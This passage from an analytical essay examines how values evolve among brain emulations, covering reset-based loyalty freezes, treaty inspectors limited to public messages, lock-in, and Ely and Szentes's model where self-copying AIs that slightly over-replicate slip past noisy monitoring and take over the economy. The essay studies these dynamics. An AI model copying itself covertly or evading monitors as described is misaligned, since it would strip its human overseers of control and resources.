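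Whether lenders keep searching for better workers depends on the size of the trade. Suppose a lender believes that one untried person in a hundred would do the work 1 per cent better than Ines, and that training each candidate costs as much as running a copy for ten years. Finding the better lawyer would then cost, on average, as much as running a copy for 1,000 years. A 1 per cent improvement repays that after 100,000 copy-years of work. A profession of a million lawyers does that much work in about five subjective weeks, so lenders would keep searching. A profession of 100 would need 1,000 subjective years, which might be the whole era. Values could therefore stay frozen for a long time in small trades, even though better-suited people existed.

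Deliberate changes to emulated minds could end a halt in selection or make it last. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), William MacAskill expects that digital people will eventually be able to choose their own beliefs and preferences precisely. A religious zealot might make her faith immune to any evidence, and a party loyalist might make his loyalty irrevocable. MacAskill adds that social pressure could lead more moderate people to do the same with opinions their community prizes. A lineage that wanted to stay the same could use such changes to remove even the slow drift that comes with age.

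### A deliberate freeze

Shulman describes how an organisation could keep its members' values constant by not letting any of them live long. It would check one emulation's loyalties through psychological tests, staged situations and direct inspection of the software, then save that emulation's state. It would run copies from the saved state and replace each with a fresh one after a short spell of work, as in his scheme for keeping workers rested.

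Copies of one saved state could staff a whole army, police force and civil service, with perhaps one official for every other resident. Shulman thinks a government could use such officials to enforce a liberal democratic constitution or to make an appalling dictatorship permanent.

Rival states could also use emulations to enforce treaties. Each state would contribute copies from its own lineage to joint inspection teams, which would watch and test everybody for violations. The inspectors could send only short, public messages, so they couldn't hide information in code. They would also be reset regularly to saved states, so a country could let them in with little fear for its secrets. Enough such treaties could unite the states into a single power that controlled copying and experiments on minds everywhere. Shulman thinks emulations would have a strong motive to build such a power, because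 it could free them from the pressure to accept dangerous alterations.

Hanson replied in a blog post, *Shulman On Superorgs*, that a single template would greatly reduce innovation. Copies assigned to different tasks adapt differently, and what they learn may be hard to merge into one mind. The emulation that does best on average may be much worse at each task than the best emulation for that task.

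He also doubted that the benefits of shared values would outweigh the drawbacks on a large scale. Evolution and human organisations have produced strong loyalty within teams and firms, but much less within nations. Property rights, contracts and trade already bring most of the gains Shulman wants, and emulations could agree to the terms of their lives, including when they would end, before anyone created them. But Hanson accepted that the workers trained for one range of tasks might all be copies of one emulation, which would make it a little easier for them to cooperate.

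Shulman partly anticipated the point about learning. If a job requires new knowledge, an employer can save a new state after the worker has acquired it, and copy that state. But the worker's values could change unnoticed before each new state is saved. Suppose a government updates its template every subjective year, and one update in a thousand includes a change of loyalty that the tests miss. Over 1,000 subjective years, which is one calendar year, the chance of at least one such change is 63 per cent.

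Updating once a decade would cut that chance to about 10 per cent, but the template would be five years out of date on average. If methods improve by 0.04 to 0.8 per cent a subjective year, as estimated earlier, the officials would be 0.2 to 4 per cent less productive than they would be with an up-to-date template. A lineage like Ines's, with a dollar a day to spare out of $91, could bear the smaller loss but not the larger, while a government without rivals could bear either.

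Changes in tasks would thus erode a freeze on values that had to survive in a competitive market, but might hardly affect one imposed by a world power. Even then, values would have stopped changing without reaching selection equilibrium, because people with different values would still gain share if anyone were free to copy them.

Carlsmith questions whether any authority could keep competition under such control. It would have to anticipate outside disruptions and internal conflicts, and stop selection at many levels at once. He also fears that success could bring tyranny, or stagnation with no more exploration or learning. He still concludes that the best futures would probably require a good deal of such restraint.

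### Replacement by other minds

Hanson expected the upload era to end when engineers built human-level artificial intelligence that ran on competitively priced hardware, or when they understood the brain well enough to merge copies or split off parts of minds. Emulation lineages might then stop gaining and losing share because employers had little use for any of them. Selection would continue among the new minds, but selection among human values would stop at whatever point it had reached.

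How far selection had gone by the end of the era would depend on how much each value affected growth. Suppose the era allowed 1,000 selection rounds, one per subjective year, and two lineages began with equal numbers. If one of them grew 1 per cent more slowly in each round, it would end with about one member for every 22,000 of the other. If it grew 0.1 per cent more slowly, it would still make up 27 per cent of their combined population. An early end would therefore preserve values that slowed growth slightly far better than values that slowed it a lot.

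If Alexander was right to doubt that emulations would arrive before artificial general intelligence, there might never be enough emulations for selection to act on. MacAskill cites forecasts on the website Metaculus that gave artificial general intelligence, on one definition, a 77 per cent chance of arriving by 2045.

### How much depends on the starting point

An emulation economy might settle on the same values wherever it started, or its final values might depend on its early history. MacAskill compares a society to a ball rolling over hills. The ball may change speed and direction many times, but it eventually settles in some valley, and which one depends on its route. He therefore thinks the constant upheaval of past centuries is poor evidence that upheaval will continue forever.

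He takes his definition of lock-in from *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. A feature of society becomes locked in at a certain time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and much less uncertain afterwards. Values become locked in globally when every powerful actor holds values from a much smaller set than before, and none is likely to adopt values outside that set.

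Lock-in and selection equilibrium can each occur without the other. Under the definition, a society could be locked in to a narrow range of booms and busts even though it never stopped changing. The lawyers who were all copies of Ruth had reached a selection equilibrium at $8 an hour, but it was not locked in, because the next scan could end it.

MacAskill's main example is a ruling power that wants to preserve a constitution. It trains an artificial intelligence to understand and enforce the text, and stores copies in several places. It can then restart the original to check whether later versions have strayed, as if American judges could ask James Madison what he had meant. This resembles Shulman's scheme, but the original serves as a judge, so the enforcers can keep learning. MacAskill also imagines Stalin filling the Politburo, the army and the police with copies of himself.

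Rulers could achieve this in stages. If they can secure their power for ten years, they may use the time to secure it for the next 20, and then for 40 after that. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". It depends on the danger shrinking at each stage. A regime with a 10 per cent chance of falling in every stage would have only a 35 per cent chance of surviving ten stages, but if the danger started at 10 per cent and halved each time, its chance would be 81 per cent.

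Emulations running at a thousand times human speed would live through 10,000 subjective years in the first ten-year stage alone, so officials who kept learning would have far more time than human officials to change their minds or conspire. Shulman's regular resets therefore matter more for a regime of emulations than for a human one.

MacAskill estimates, from his own judgement rather than a model, that the expected variance in the future's value will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or loss of control to machines.

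Competition might preserve initial differences in values. Carlsmith discusses the "strategy-stealing assumption", the idea that people with good values can copy their rivals' strategies and so need not fall behind. Marta fell behind because she went to concerts every evening. If she saved as much as Ines and postponed all her concerts until the end of the era, her lineage would grow just as fast. Selection would then favour patience but leave the patient lineages' other values in their original proportions.

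Carlsmith doubts that the assumption holds against a competitor that wants nothing except growth, which he compares to a locust. Someone who hopes to enjoy her resources later will hold some back, while the locust will burn a whole galaxy's resources to reach the next one slightly sooner. Ordinary rivals in an arms race would both prefer to spend less and might agree to do so, but a locust has no such preference and so no reason to agree. If an advantage of this kind is large, competition would keep pushing lineages towards valuing growth for its own sake, and their starting values would matter less and less. Carlsmith isn't sure what would result, perhaps a single strategy repeated everywhere or a wide variety that never stopped changing.

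### A stable outcome with nothing left for people

Ely and Szentes (2024), in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, model a case in which competition can rest at only one outcome, which is very bad. Their machines are artificial intelligences that copy themselves, not emulations. Each machine uses electricity, which is in fixed supply, to produce output. Its software directs the first h units of output to making copies of the machine and the rest to making goods for people. People own the electricity and the firms, and decide how much electricity each machine receives, but they cannot change its software. A machine wears out after one round of production, so in the efficient economy h is 1, meaning that each machine replaces itself once and uses the rest of its output for goods.

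A copying error now produces a few machines with h slightly above 1. If buyers can see exactly how every machine is programmed, the market can price these machines at zero. Firms then have no reason to give them enough electricity to make extra copies, so the machines never spread. Efficient production can therefore be stable.

If buyers see only a noisy measure of how many copies a machine's maker produced, rogue machines can pass as normal ones. A machine that makes 1 per cent too many copies gains 1 per cent in numbers, but it risks giving a reading that no normal machine could give. Ely and Szentes show that for a small enough excess, the gain always outweighs the risk, however precise the measure. In the only stable equilibrium, machines produce nothing but machines, the price of electricity falls to zero, and people have nothing to consume. Each machine gets just enough electricity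 to replace itself once, so no variant can multiply faster.

The theorem establishes which outcome is stable but not how long an economy would take to leave the efficient one, which matters if the era is short. Suppose large measurement errors are rarer than small ones, in proportion to their size, up to some maximum, and buyers scrap every machine with a suspicious reading. Then the fastest-spreading excess and its speed are as follows.

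| Largest measurement error | Fastest-spreading excess | Growth over normal machines, per generation | Generations to go from one machine in a million to half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of normal copying | 1% | 0.5% | about 2,800 |
| 1% of normal copying | 0.01% | 0.005% | about 280,000 |

Making the measure ten times as precise slows the takeover a hundredfold. If a generation of emulations lasted one subjective year, the takeover in the second row would take about 280 calendar years, far longer than Hanson's era. Good monitoring could therefore hold an economy near a theoretically unstable outcome throughout that era.

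Emulated workers would fit the model only in part. Ines's extra copies cost her money, and a lender could see that spending in her accounts more easily than it could read her motives. Employers could also return to an archived version of her if her descendants began to copy themselves too eagerly, while the people in the model have no such archive. But if lineages owned their earnings and could hide a small part of what they spent on copies, those that spent slightly more would gain in the same way as the rogue machines. The gain would not depend on the lawyers' tasks, so a new drafting tool would not reverse it.
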